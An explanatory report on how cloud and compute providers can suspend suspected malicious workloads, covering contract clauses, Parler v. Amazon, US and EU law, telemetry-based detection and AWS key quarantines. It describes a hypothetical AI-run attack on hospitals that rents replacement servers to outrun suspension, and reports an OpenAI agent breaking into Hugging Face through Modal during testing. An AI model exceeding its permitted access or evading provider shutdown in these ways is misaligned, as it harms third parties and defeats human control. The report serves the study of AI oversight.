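# Cloud and compute providers' power to suspend suspected malicious workloads

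## What a compute provider is and what it can switch off

A compute provider is a company that runs other people's programs on its own machines for a fee. Websites, company databases and AI systems run on these machines, and so do phishing pages and programs that mine cryptocurrency at a stranger's expense. The provider owns the hardware and controls the software that allocates it, so it can cut off a customer under an ordinary commercial contract, without a court order or proof of the customer's identity. Researchers who study AI regulation are interested in this power because it might also stop a rogue AI, an AI system that acts outside the control of the people responsible for it.

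Cases in which a provider stops a harmful program on a rented machine differ in what the provider noticed, whether an automatic rule, an employee at the abuse desk or a manager triggered the response, and how long it took. Time to action is the time from the first harmful act to the moment the provider blocks the activity. Companies often start counting later, such as when they detect the activity or receive an abuse report (a complaint from an outsider that a customer is doing harm), so their figures leave out whatever happened before anyone noticed.

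### Kinds of provider

A general cloud, such as Amazon's cloud division, AWS, rents out storage, databases and virtual machines, which are slices of a physical computer that each behave like a separate computer. An AWS account is easy to open, since the June 2026 customer agreement requires a valid email address and a valid form of payment. Other firms, such as Genesis Cloud, specialize in renting out graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most AI models train and run.

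A sandbox service runs code in a sealed compartment. Modal's *Code Sandbox for AI* describes compartments that have their own processor and memory and let customers set time limits and network restrictions. Much of the demand comes from AI agents, which are AI models that work through a task by issuing commands and reading the results. Relevance AI, a customer that Modal (2025) presents, uses the sandboxes to run code its agents have just written.

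Model companies sell a narrower service. Anthropic's customers, who are bound by a usage policy, send text to a model through a programming interface and get text back, but they never choose what software the machines run. For that reason, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), the fullest study of providers as enforcers of AI rules, excludes such services from its definition of a compute provider. They still matter here because a model company can close an account as readily as a cloud provider can. The categories also overlap within single firms. Google Cloud, for example, offers sandboxes for untrusted code (*Code execution in Cloud Run*) alongside ordinary virtual machines.

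### What happens in a suspension

A suspension is a temporary block that the provider can lift. It can cover a whole account, one project within it, or a single workload (a program or set of programs that a customer runs). When Google Cloud suspends a project, every workload in the project stops. When it suspends a billing account, everything the account pays for stops, across all its projects. Disabling one person's account may stop nothing, because a project with another active owner keeps running.

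A suspension first takes away the customer's ability to manage their machines. Customers do this by sending commands to the provider's management interface, using a password or a key (a long secret string that a program presents instead of a password). Once the provider refuses those commands, the customer can't start new machines. Some suspensions stop there. A Google Cloud reseller, for example, can block a customer from creating new virtual machines but let them keep using and modifying existing projects. Confluent, a data service, also withdraws management access from customers whose plan has lapsed before it deactivates their keys. Neither step would do much about a harmful program that was already running.

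To stop such a program, the provider has to shut down the machine it runs on. According to Microsoft's *Azure subscription states*, as it stood in 2024, Azure then releases the hardware assigned to the virtual machines, returns their temporary network addresses to the pool, and makes storage read-only. A provider that wants to examine a machine before shutting it down can block its network traffic and leave the program running.

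Customers can still delete resources in a disabled Azure subscription. Microsoft lists mainly unpaid bills and spending limits as reasons for disabling one, but in an abuse case the same permission would let an attacker delete evidence. In a suspended AWS account, by contrast, customers cannot delete resources, and support staff cannot do it on their behalf.

All providers keep stored data after a shutdown, but for very different periods. The published timetables mostly cover customers who have not paid, and those who break the rules can get less time. *Deleting user data* (2024), from the GPU rental firm Nebius AI, sets a separate and much shorter period for customers who violate their agreement.

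| Provider | Immediate effect of suspension | Stored data |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Customer cannot delete resources | Account closes after 30 days; closure becomes permanent 60 days later, and deletion follows |
| Google Cloud | Workloads shut down; users lose access | Marked for deletion after nine months; full deletion about 30 days later |
| Microsoft (Azure) | Machines stop; storage is read-only | Permanent deletion after 1 to 90 days, depending on the subscription |
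| Nebius AI | Machines stop | Kept for 60 days, or 7 after a breach of the agreement; deletion within a further 72 hours |

These periods give honest customers time to recover their files and investigators time to gather evidence. A suspended AI system's files also stay on the provider's disks during this time, so the customer can start the system again if the provider lifts the block.

Providers can also take milder measures. Throttling slows a workload without stopping it, and Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could reduce the computing power behind a suspicious workload while it investigates. A provider can also quarantine a leaked key by removing its dangerous permissions, which leaves the rest of the account alone and is a narrow enough step for software to take automatically.

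Termination permanently ends the contract and the account. Genesis Cloud bans customers who have been suspended for 90 days without reinstatement, or whose suspicious usage resumes after reinstatement. The ban applies to an account, so the person behind it may open another. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote a model procedure for terminating cloud accounts, but it expressly does not cover abusers who return.

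These measures affect only the provider's own systems. For example, according to cPanel's *Account Suspension Versus Bandwidth Limiting and Account Termination*, a guide to software for web-hosting firms, a suspended account still receives email, and any database it keeps on Amazon's machines keeps running.

Providers sometimes warn a customer before suspending a project. Google Cloud requires the project's owner to fix a violation immediately and may suspend the project if the owner does not. A warning lowers the risk of suspending a customer who had done nothing harmful (a false positive), but the program keeps running while the owner considers it. A provider also does not have to establish who or what is behind the activity (attribution) before suspending a project. A customer who appeals to Google Cloud must explain what caused the problem, whether the behaviour was intentional and whether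 an intruder had compromised the project, so Google can evidently suspend a project before these questions are answered.

### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues used interviews and the privacy policies of large and small providers to find out what these companies already record. All of them hold sign-up data such as names, card details, device identifiers and the network addresses customers log in from. They know what hardware each customer has rented and for how many hours, because they bill for it. They measure power consumption and the traffic between machines to keep the service running well, and some also record how busy each chip is. Customers can fake much of the sign-up data, but the billing records are almost impossible to falsify.

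Providers also log calls to the management interface, and Nebius AI keeps these logs for 12 months for security investigations and fraud prevention. Because a machine's external traffic crosses the provider's network, the provider can see which addresses the machine contacts and how much data it sends, even if the content is encrypted. An account that has run one small server for two years and suddenly requests a hundred GPUs stands out from these records alone.

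A provider can often tell whether a customer is training an AI model without opening the customer's files. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that uses nine readings Nvidia GPUs already report, including power draw, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari collected these readings once a second during 1,404 runs of AI training, AI inference (running a finished model) and unrelated work such as video rendering. The classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest workloads, which were not in its training data and some of which the researchers had disguised. It also labelled about 3% of the non-training runs as training. At a large cloud, that error rate would affect many innocent customers, so Rahman and Tajdari expect providers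 to set a stricter threshold.

Power draw alone may be enough to identify the type of workload, if someone measures it finely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) said in April that power monitoring cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling without other signals. By September, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, had distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy by sampling the current flowing into one GPU ten million times a second. The April conclusion probably still holds for coarse meters that cover a whole data centre.

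Identifying the type of computation does not reveal its purpose, though. A model that writes phishing emails and a model that answers customers' questions both run inference, and the methods in these experiments could not distinguish them. Heim and colleagues likewise concluded in 2024 that providers can easily cut off an account, and routinely do, but cannot single out a dangerous model without looking at the customer's code or data.

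Whether a provider can inspect customers' workloads depends partly on how it designed its system. Google Cloud sells a security service that reads the memory of customers' virtual machines from the hypervisor, the layer of software that creates and runs them. It scans each machine at startup and every 30 minutes after that, and the scans are on by default for customers on the premium security plan. The scanner recognises mining programs and other malware only by known patterns. It can also detect unfamiliar rootkits, which are tools that hide an intruder's presence, because it compares the core of the operating system with what a clean copy should contain. A new attack program that does not alter that core could well go undetected. AWS, by contrast, built its system so that no employee and no other system can read the memory of a customer's machine, and accepts that its engineers therefore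 sometimes cannot debug a fault in place.

Confidential computing prevents the provider from reading a machine's memory, because the processor encrypts it with keys that the provider never holds. The processor also detects tampering and issues a signed statement of the software loaded at startup, which the customer can check remotely. Google's scanner cannot read these machines. The technique began with ordinary processors, and Nvidia extended it to GPUs with its Hopper generation of chips (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2025).

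According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), that first version, on Hopper chips, left the GPU's own memory and the links between GPUs unencrypted, and only Microsoft and Google offered it in production. The next generation, Blackwell, also encrypts the links. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a slowdown of about 1–3% for well-configured inference and 10–13% for training on eight GPUs. Both work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, and they assumed the system was secure.

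Confidential computing stops a provider from reading a workload, but the provider can still turn the machine off, with less evidence to go on. It still knows who pays, how many GPUs run and where the traffic goes. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential computing did not increase energy use, so a power reading may still reveal the type of work. The hardware protects the program's secrecy and integrity but does not guarantee that it keeps running.

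### Model host and relay host

An AI-run attack may spread over several providers, and then it matters which of them acts. Suppose someone rents eight GPUs from a rental firm and installs a freely downloadable model on them, with a control program that directs it against hospital networks. The model's commands reach the hospitals through a small server at a general cloud, and its scanning tools run at a sandbox service. The rental firm is the model host, meaning that it operates the machines the model runs on. The cloud and the sandbox service are relay hosts, which the attacker uses to pass on traffic, store files or run tools while the main program runs elsewhere.

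A hospital's security staff notice the connection attempts, trace the address to the cloud and send an abuse report. An employee there checks the traffic and suspends the server forty minutes later. By then the control program has rented a replacement from another company. The rental firm could have stopped the model itself, but it has received no complaint and can see only that a customer pays on time and keeps eight GPUs busy. If the attacker had bought access to a commercial model instead, the instructions and replies would have passed through the systems of the company running it, giving that company far better evidence than the rental firm has.

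In July 2026, an AI agent of OpenAI's used Modal's machines as a relay to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. One of Modal's customers had put an application online that ran code from anyone on the internet, with no login, and the agent used it. Modal's technology chief told Axios that the platform itself was never compromised (*OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, 2026). Modal could have suspended the customer's account, but the agent had no account of its own.

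## The suspension clauses and their test in court: Parler v. Amazon

A provider's right to cut off a customer comes from the contract the customer accepts when opening an account. AWS customers can accept it by clicking a button or simply by starting to use the service. *Service Suspension Rights*, by ConductAtlas, a company that tracks changes in online terms, reports suspension clauses at 276 of the 352 platforms the company follows. These clauses are ordinary business practice and have little to do with AI. Their wording varies, and it determines how sure a provider must be before suspending a customer and what the provider owes the customer if it was wrong.

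### The AWS agreement

Section 4.1 of AWS's customer agreement of 1 June 2026 allows AWS to suspend all or part of what a customer rents "immediately upon notice" if it "reasonably determine[s]" that the customer's use may pose a security risk to AWS or any third party, could harm AWS's systems or another customer's, could expose someone to liability, or could be fraudulent. AWS may also suspend customers if it reasonably determines that they are in material breach of the agreement, have not paid, or are going out of business.

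The word "could" makes suspension considerably easier to justify, because AWS only has to conclude that a workload might reasonably be fraudulent or be damaging other systems. A security risk is also only a possibility, even though the agreement uses the stricter-sounding "poses" there. A rented server that probes a hospital's network for weaknesses would probably qualify before it had broken into anything. The clause covers risks to any third party, so the hospital need not be an AWS customer.

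AWS can give notice by email or by posting on its website, and an email counts as received when AWS sends it, even if the customer never reads it. AWS can therefore send the email and block the account in the same minute, without advance warning. A customer giving AWS formal notice must use fax, courier, registered post or personal delivery, and a registered letter takes effect three business days after posting.

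Section 2.1 makes AWS customers responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, whether or not they authorized it, unless AWS's breach of the agreement caused it. AWS can therefore suspend an account used in an attack before determining whether the customer or someone with a stolen key carried it out. The same rule would apply if an AI agent exceeded its instructions.

Customers must cut off any of their own users whom they find causing a breach of the agreement. A sandbox service that rented its machines from AWS would have this duty. If an attacker got into the sandboxes, AWS could suspend the whole service, including the sandboxes of uninvolved users, or leave the service to deal with the one user.

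Section 2.1 also limits customers to one account per email address unless a service's terms permit more. A suspended customer can get around that limit by creating a new email address, at least until AWS connects the two accounts some other way.

Section 1.4 restricts how AWS can gather evidence. AWS promises not to access or use a customer's content except as necessary to maintain or provide its services, or to comply with the law or a binding government order. The section does not mention abuse investigations. AWS could plausibly argue that it is maintaining its services when a workload threatens AWS's own network, but the argument is weaker if the workload harms only outsiders. AWS can still suspend a customer without opening any files, since an abuse report and a record of the machine's traffic may well support a reasonable determination.

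The same section bars AWS from giving a customer's content to a government or another company unless this is necessary to comply with the law or a binding order. That could slow the response to an attack spread over several providers, because an AWS employee who found the attacker's tools on a rented disk could not simply send copies to the firm hosting the AI model.

Termination is generally slower than suspension. Section 5.2 lets AWS end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. If AWS has grounds to suspend a customer, it can terminate immediately if the problem cannot be fixed, or if the customer has not fixed it within 30 days of being suspended. AWS can also terminate immediately to comply with "requests of governmental entities". A request does not have to be a court order, so an official could ask AWS to remove a workload, and AWS could agree without involving a court.

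Customers whom AWS terminates without cause have 30 days to retrieve their files, if they have paid their bills. AWS makes no such promise to customers it terminates for cause or at a government's request. Investigators therefore cannot rely on the contract to preserve an attacker's files after AWS terminates the account, even if AWS usually keeps them for a while.

The agreement permits AWS to suspend customers but does not require it to. It also gives outsiders no right to enforce its terms, so the hospital could not sue under the contract to make AWS stop the probing. AWS keeps the right to act on later violations even if it overlooks an earlier one.

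### What "reasonably" changed

AWS can change the agreement at any time by posting a new version, and it appears to have narrowed the suspension clause between early May and June 2026. The June text has "if we reasonably determine" and "material breach" where the copy that ConductAtlas captured on 8 May has only "if we determine" and "breach". The earlier wording was probably years old, because the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021) describes the clause without either qualification.

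Under the old text, AWS could argue that its honest judgement was enough, but a customer can now argue that no sensible provider would have reached the same conclusion from the same information. AWS therefore needs evidence it can show later, such as a log of connection attempts or a credible abuse report. It can still suspend as quickly as before, because nobody reviews the decision until after the suspension.

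The word "material" protects a customer from losing an account over a trivial breach. It probably matters less in security cases, because AWS can suspend for a security risk or possible liability without showing any breach.

### Google Cloud and Microsoft

Google Cloud treats ordinary violations differently from urgent ones. Under its mid-2025 terms, Google notifies customers of an ordinary violation of its acceptable use policy, which lists what they may not do with the service. If they don't correct the violation within 24 hours, Google may suspend them. ConductAtlas' summary of the terms dated 12 October 2026 still includes the 24-hour rule.

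A program could do a lot of damage in 24 hours, so the exceptions matter. Google may suspend immediately if it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its own services or other customers, or to comply with the law. It may also do so if it suspects an intruder has got into the account. Suspicion is the lowest standard of evidence in either company's terms, and it suits cases of stolen keys because the real customer also wants the activity to stop.

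Google's protective exception is narrower than AWS's because it covers Google and its customers but not third parties in general. It would not cover an attack on a hospital that buys nothing from Google. Another exception closes this gap by letting Google immediately suspend anyone who breaches its use restrictions, one of which forbids using the service in violation of the acceptable use policy. Read literally, this lets Google skip the 24 hours for any violation of the policy.

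In practice, Google seems to reserve immediate suspension for serious cases. Its help page warns that Google might suspend a project without notice if a violation creates "an emergency security issue". Google's terms require it to lift an immediate suspension once the problem is resolved, and to explain the reason if the customer asks, unless the law forbids it. AWS's suspension clause contains neither requirement.

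Google also gives itself more explicit permission to look for evidence. When it investigates a possible policy violation, it may review the customer's applications, data and projects. Google uses automated tools to look for abuse of its generative AI services, and it may log a customer's prompts when the tools flag something. That provision dates to October 2024, according to Google Cloud's record of changes.

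By June 2026, the Google Cloud acceptable use policy also applied expressly to AI agents. ConductAtlas found that the October 2026 terms name agents in the use restrictions as well, including the ban on high-risk activities. A customer would therefore struggle to argue that only the agent had broken the rules.

Google has also made termination easier. Its terms used to give a customer in material breach 30 days to fix the problem before Google could terminate for the breach. ConductAtlas (2026) recorded a revision of 2 September 2026 that lets Google terminate immediately if it reasonably determines that the breach cannot be fixed. AWS's June agreement has a similar rule for problems that cannot be fixed.

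Microsoft's published wording is looser about evidence but stricter about scope. The February 2025 version of *For Online Services*, a part of Microsoft's product terms that applies to Azure, promised reasonable notice "unless Microsoft believes an immediate suspension is required". That sentence does not require the belief to be reasonable. According to Microsoft's *Online transaction risk management guide*, which is partly for resellers, the company acts on both confirmed and suspected violations. Microsoft does promise to suspend "only to the extent reasonably necessary", which favours stopping one virtual machine over shutting down a whole subscription.

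| Provider | Trigger | Standard of evidence | Notice | Limits and remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, June 2026 | Security risk, possible harm, liability or fraud; material breach | Reasonable determination | Email or web posting, effective at once | Arbitration for US customers; damages capped at 12 months' fees |
| Google Cloud, ordinary violation | Violation of the acceptable use policy | Google becomes aware of a violation | Request to correct it within 24 hours | Suspension lasts until the customer corrects the violation; same cap |
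| Google Cloud, immediate suspension | Danger to Google or its customers; possible intruder; legal requirement; breach of use restrictions | Reasonable belief, or suspicion of an intruder | No advance notice required | Google lifts the suspension once the problem is resolved and gives reasons on request; same cap |
| Microsoft | Violation of the acceptable use policy | Confirmed or suspected violation | Reasonable notice, unless Microsoft believes it must act immediately | Suspension only as far as reasonably necessary |

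These are standard terms, and the largest customers may have different ones. Google's terms expressly do not apply to customers who have signed an offline version of the agreement. A company that rents thousands of GPUs to train AI models could negotiate a longer warning or a higher standard of evidence. The published clauses are therefore a better guide to how a provider would treat an unknown customer who signs up with a credit card than to how it would treat a major AI developer.

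### What a mistaken suspension costs the provider

A customer who loses business because of a false positive can recover little under the standard terms. AWS provides its services "as is" and does not promise that they will be uninterrupted. Section 9.1 of its agreement excludes liability for lost profits, lost customers and the unavailability of the service. Section 9.2 caps any remaining liability at the amount the customer paid for the affected services in the previous 12 months.

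Suppose an online shop pays AWS $3,000 a month and loses $400,000 in sales when AWS wrongly suspends it for four days. Under the agreement, the shop could not recover its lost profits. For any other loss, it could recover at most $36,000, a year's fees. AWS could also bill it for the four days and would not owe it the usual outage credits. Because the cap depends on fees already paid, a customer who had opened an account the week before could recover almost nothing.

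Google Cloud also excludes lost profits and caps its liability at 12 months' fees, or $5,000 for free services. Neither company can exclude liability where the law forbids it. For customers in the European Union, AWS's exclusions and cap do not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A careless click by an abuse-desk employee might not count as gross negligence, but ignoring clear proof that a customer was innocent might.

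The agreement also protects AWS if it fails to suspend an attacker. Customers must defend AWS against third-party claims over their use of the service and pay any resulting losses. If the hospital sued, AWS could demand payment from the customer, though that right is worth little against an attacker who used a stolen card. The hospital never agreed to AWS's liability cap, so its claim would depend on general law.

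A provider that suspends an ordinary customer by mistake therefore risks little in damages. It may still lose the customer and its reputation for reliability, and those risks are more likely to make it hesitate than fear of a lawsuit.

### Parler v. Amazon Web Services

A federal court in Seattle tested AWS's suspension clause in January 2021, in a dispute over posts on the social network Parler. Parler, founded in 2018, competed with Twitter and was popular with conservatives. It had run its app and website on AWS since June 2018 and claimed 15 million accounts. It preferred to remove as little user content as possible.

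In the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, AWS and Parler gave different accounts of the weeks before the suspension. AWS said it had received reports that Parler was failing to moderate posts that encouraged violence, and had repeatedly raised its concerns. Parler's chief executive, John Matze, said AWS knew about Parler's efforts to improve moderation and had seemed keen to expand the contract. Parler said AWS first told the company it was in material breach only hours before cutting off its service.

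On 6 January, supporters of President Trump attacked the US Capitol. Twitter and Facebook banned Trump two days later, and Parler reported a rush of new users. It acknowledged a backlog of about 26,000 posts that potentially encouraged violence. On 9 January, AWS emailed Parler to say that it would suspend the account at 11:59 p.m. Pacific time the next day. AWS said it was doing so because Parler had no effective process for complying with its terms and posed "a very real risk to public safety". AWS cut off the service during the night of 10 January.

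Parler sued the next morning. It first asked for an emergency order without showing that it had tried to notify AWS, and the court made it do so. Both sides then filed written arguments, and Judge Barbara Rothstein held a hearing by video on 14 January. She ruled a week later, ten days after Parler sued. Rosenblatt (2021) reported in *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back* that Parler was by then relying on a Russian-owned service for a bare-bones web presence.

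Parler asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would have made AWS restore the service until the case was decided. To get one, a party normally has to show that it is likely to win its case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance between the two sides favours it, and that the order would serve the public interest. Rothstein found that Parler had failed to show any of these.

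Parler based its contract claim on a provision that let either side terminate the agreement if the other was in material breach and had not cured the breach within 30 days of receiving notice. AWS had given Parler less than two days. However, the next provision let AWS terminate immediately whenever it had the right to suspend, and AWS could suspend any customer in breach. Parler had not denied that some posts violated AWS's policy. Rothstein therefore concluded that AWS had been entitled to act at once.

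AWS insisted that it had suspended Parler, not terminated the contract. Rothstein saw no need to decide the point, because the agreement then allowed both measures in the same circumstances.

Parler also accused AWS of conspiring with Twitter to eliminate a competitor, since AWS had acted against Parler and left Twitter alone. Rothstein called the evidence for this "dwindlingly slight". An AWS executive swore that, to the executive's knowledge, the two companies had never discussed any action against Parler, and that AWS did not host Twitter's main feed. AWS had signed a contract in December 2020 to host the feed but had not started. Parler's third claim, that AWS had wrongfully interfered with its business, failed largely because, under Washington law, a company does not act improperly when it exercises its contractual rights in good faith.

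Rothstein accepted that being driven out of business could count as irreparable harm but made no finding on whether this was likely. Parler weakened its position by admitting that money could make up for much of the harm. That reasoning is a problem for cloud customers in general, because a court is less willing to order a provider to restore service if damages would be an adequate remedy, yet contracts like AWS's current one exclude or cap most damages.

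Rothstein gave AWS's safety argument considerable weight. She accepted that forcing AWS to host violent posts would interfere with its efforts to keep its services from promoting violence, and she rejected any suggestion that the public interest required it to host them. A provider that had suspended a workload carrying out a cyberattack could make a similar argument, perhaps more easily, since it would not need to show that words might lead to violence.

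### What the ruling left open

Rothstein had to predict the likely winner from written arguments and sworn statements, before either side could demand documents from the other. She expressly declined to dismiss Parler's claims, and Rosenblatt noted that Parler could continue its suit. The ruling does not bind other courts, but it shows that a suspended customer may be unable to get back online quickly even if it goes straight to a judge.

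The facts also unusually favoured AWS, because Parler did not dispute that some of its users' posts broke the rules. The court therefore did not have to decide how much evidence AWS needs when a customer denies a violation, so the ruling offers little guidance for a customer whom an automatic rule has mistaken for a criminal. Parler also did not argue that AWS had violated its right to free speech, since the First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies like AWS.

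Under the June 2026 agreement, AWS could probably still suspend a company in Parler's position immediately. A backlog of 26,000 posts that might encourage violence looks like a material breach, and AWS could also point to possible liability. The distinction between suspension and termination made no difference in 2021, but immediate termination would now be harder to justify. Parler said it was already building a better moderation system, which suggests that it could have remedied the problem. If so, AWS would have to wait 30 days after the suspension before terminating for cause.

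The dispute would also probably be private. The June agreement requires binding arbitration for most disputes with US customers, which means a private arbitrator decides and courts have only limited power to review the decision. The customer must first send AWS a letter describing the claim. The arbitrator must apply the contract as a court would and can order AWS to restore an account. Google's standard terms, by contrast, let its US business customers sue in the courts of Santa Clara County, California.

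In February 2023, Google Cloud added a section to its terms that addresses a problem close to the one AWS complained about with Parler. It applies to customers who use Google's servers mainly to host other people's content. They must publish rules on what they prohibit, provide a public way to report violations, and review reports promptly. A customer without such a process breaches the terms even if nobody has complained about a particular post.

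### US law on monitoring

A contract cannot authorize everything a provider might do to investigate a customer. The US federal Wiretap Act generally prohibits intercepting other people's electronic communications, but it lets communication providers' staff do so as a necessary part of delivering the service or protecting the provider's "rights or property". A cloud company can therefore examine traffic that threatens its own network.

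The exception fits less well when the danger is to someone other than the provider. If a rented server is used to attack a hospital without straining the cloud, the provider has to argue that the abuse of its machines itself harms its property. It could also rely on consent, because the Act permits interception when one party to the communication has agreed to it. That gives providers a reason to reserve inspection rights in their terms, as Google does.

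The Stored Communications Act lets a provider examine communications stored on its own systems and disclose their contents when necessary to protect its rights or property. A provider may also volunteer contents to the government if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious physical injury requires it, such as an attack on a hospital's life-support equipment. AWS's agreement is stricter than the statute. It allows disclosure of content only when the law or a binding order requires it, and the emergency exception doesn't meet that standard because it permits disclosure without requiring it.

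Records that do not reveal contents, such as the addresses a customer logged in from, are easier to share. The Act lets providers give them to other private companies, though a provider's own privacy promises may prevent it. Sharing these records would help a relay host warn the host of the model behind an attack. Neither statute requires a provider to monitor its customers or restricts its ability to turn off a machine.

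### The EU Digital Services Act

European law places more emphasis on how a provider makes and explains its decision. The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, imposes duties on hosting services, which store information at a customer's request. Its preamble lists cloud computing and web hosting as examples. A rented server with a disk clearly fits the definition, but a GPU service that runs a computation and keeps nothing afterwards may not.

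Under the Act, hosts must give outsiders an easy electronic way to report illegal content, handle reports promptly and objectively, and tell the person who complained what they decided. A host is generally not liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, but a sufficiently precise report can give it that knowledge. It must then act "expeditiously" to keep its protection from liability. The Act does not set a deadline in hours, and it bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor everything customers store.

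These rules fit phishing pages and malware files better than servers that send suspicious traffic. A page or file is plainly information that a host stores, and its illegality may be obvious from the report. With suspicious traffic, the harm lies in what a program does, and there may be no particular file to remove. An abuse report about such traffic might therefore fall outside the Act, even if the provider's contract would let it suspend the customer immediately.

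A host that restricts a customer because of illegal content or a breach of its content terms must provide a statement of reasons. The duty covers suspending the service or the account as well as removing a single file. The statement must describe the facts behind the decision, identify the legal or contractual ground, explain any use of automation and tell the customer how to challenge the decision. If the host has the customer's electronic contact details, it must send the statement no later than the date on which it imposes the restriction. It can act first and explain later the same day, so the duty need not slow an urgent suspension. The duty requires more than AWS's contract, which calls for notice but does not specify its contents.

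A host that learns of information that raises suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety must also promptly inform the police or judicial authorities. This duty applies to cloud and web-hosting companies of any size. It goes further than US law, which lets providers choose whether to disclose information in an emergency.

The Act's stricter appeal rules, which require an internal complaints system and participation in out-of-court dispute settlement, apply only to online platforms, meaning services that spread their users' information to the public. These rules would cover a social network like Parler unless it was small enough to be exempt. The cloud company that runs its servers would not count as a platform merely because it supplies the infrastructure. A business that loses its cloud account in Europe is therefore entitled to reasons under the Act, but may have to rely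 on the contract or the courts to get the account back.

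## Stolen keys and cryptocurrency mining: automatic action

Providers act fastest against stolen keys. If a programmer uploads a file to GitHub, a code-sharing site, with an AWS access key left in it, anyone who finds the key can use part of the AWS account. Thieves typically use these keys to mine cryptocurrency or run AI models at the account holder's expense.

AWS used to respond to leaked keys by telephone. In adamj.eu's *What Happened When One of My AWS Keys Was Leaked* (2019), a workshop teacher says AWS called within minutes of a participant uploading a key, but the teacher was listening to a conference talk and didn't answer. AWS created its first quarantine policy in August 2020, and the first response is now automated.

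### How the quarantine works

GitHub scans public files for strings that look like keys and reports any AWS keys to AWS. Each key belongs to a user, which is one login within a customer's account, with its own permissions. AWS then attaches a quarantine policy to that user, which is a list of commands AWS will refuse. *CloudKeys in the Air*, a 2023 study by Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, points out that AWS does this because the key is public, without waiting for anyone to misuse it.

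AWS also emails the customer and opens a support case. Hercz, in *What happens when you leak AWS credentials*, reproduces an email AWS sent him in March 2023. In it, AWS called the leak a violation of the customer agreement and told him to replace the key and look for unauthorized activity. He also had to answer the support case to restore full access, "prevent suspension" and apply for a reduction of any resulting bill. AWS therefore reserves the option of suspending the account after the quarantine if the customer does nothing.

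The policy denies the commands a thief is likely to try first. The user can't start virtual machines, create new users or keys, or delete stored files. The user also can't detach policies from users, so a thief can't use the stolen key to remove the quarantine. The list of denied commands had 60 entries in the version Hercz published and 99 after AWS edited it in March 2026. Sysdig, a cloud security firm, noted one of the expansions in October 2024. The newer entries include reading stored files and sending requests to AI models.

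Machines already running continue to run, and the key still works for any command not on the list. The March 2026 list omits the commands for shutting down virtual machines and writing files to storage, so a thief whose key carried those permissions could still take a company's servers offline or overwrite its data. The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* makes a similar criticism.

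AWS could prevent all of this by deleting the key, but a customer's own programs may depend on it. If an online shop uses the leaked key to save each order, deleting it would stop the shop from taking orders. AWS describes the policy as a way to limit unauthorized charges "while not impacting the existing resources". Additions since 2023 have made that less true, because a program that uses the leaked key to read stored files now fails as soon as AWS attaches the policy.

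Under AWS's approach, customers have to replace the key themselves, and many never do. Truffle Security (2026), which makes tools for finding leaked keys, collected AWS keys that appeared in public between August 2022 and August 2026. ITPro's *Researchers warn thousands of active AWS access keys are publicly exposed* reports that the firm retested 10,616 of them and found that 88% still worked. Techzine reported that AWS had already flagged 929 of the keys as compromised, some more than three years earlier. Their owners had evidently not acted on the warnings, and AWS had not disabled the keys.

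The working keys included 526 root keys, which belong to the account as a whole and have full control of it. According to AWS's documentation, the quarantine policy attaches to users, groups and roles (sets of permissions that a person or program can take on temporarily), so it probably cannot restrain a root key. AWS would therefore need a less targeted measure for the most dangerous leaks.

### Experiments with planted keys

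Several researchers have deliberately published working keys to see whether AWS or thieves reacted first. Hercz uploaded one key to a public GitHub repository, a project's collection of files and their past versions. The key could only list the contents of a single storage folder.

Unit 42 ran a more elaborate version in 2023. Its researchers copied randomly chosen public repositories, added a key to a random file in each and immediately deleted the key, which stayed readable in the file's history. They created a new AWS account for each round because the thief they were tracking had begun to ignore accounts that leaked keys repeatedly. When they lightly disguised the keys with Base64, a standard encoding, nobody used them.

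Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) tested another kind of leak. The company put keys in 75 private repositories, then made the repositories public for between one minute and 12 hours.

| Test | How the key leaked | First use by an outsider | Quarantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hercz, March 2023 | Uploaded to a public repository | 80 seconds after the leak | 67 seconds after the leak |
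| Unit 42, August 2023 | Uploaded to a public repository, then deleted from the current version | About 4 minutes after the quarantine | Within 2 minutes of the leak |
| Codatus, 2026 | Private repository made public | 6 minutes after the leak, at the earliest | 4.5 to 9 hours after the leak |

In the two 2023 tests, AWS restricted the key before a thief had used it. Hercz saw a burst of commands 13 seconds after the quarantine and thought they had got through because AWS needed a moment to apply the quarantine policy. A simpler explanation is that the thief's software was requesting lists of resources, and the policy does not block most such requests. The one refusal Hercz shows was caused by the key's own narrow permissions rather than the quarantine policy.

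The Codatus result is much less favourable to AWS. Outsiders used the keys 139 times, 38 of them after Codatus had made the repositories private again. Nearly all the uses only checked that a key still worked, but one machine used keys from two of the repositories to request lists of virtual machines and databases. Codatus says GitHub's scan began as soon as a repository became public, but it does not establish whether GitHub reported the keys late or AWS responded late. Codatus is also about to sell a product that warns customers when a repository becomes public, so it benefits from an alarming result. Still, a delay of several hours would give an automated thief ample time to use a key.

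A key leaked outside GitHub may get no response. *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys*, published on ramimac.me, reports that AWS had not quarantined a key a week after it was deliberately posted on GitLab, a rival code-sharing site. The quick response therefore depends on another company finding the key and telling AWS.

### Mining on stolen accounts

Cryptocurrency miners earn digital coins by performing large numbers of calculations. Mining is rarely profitable on machines rented at full price, but it can be for a thief who uses someone else's account without paying for the machines.

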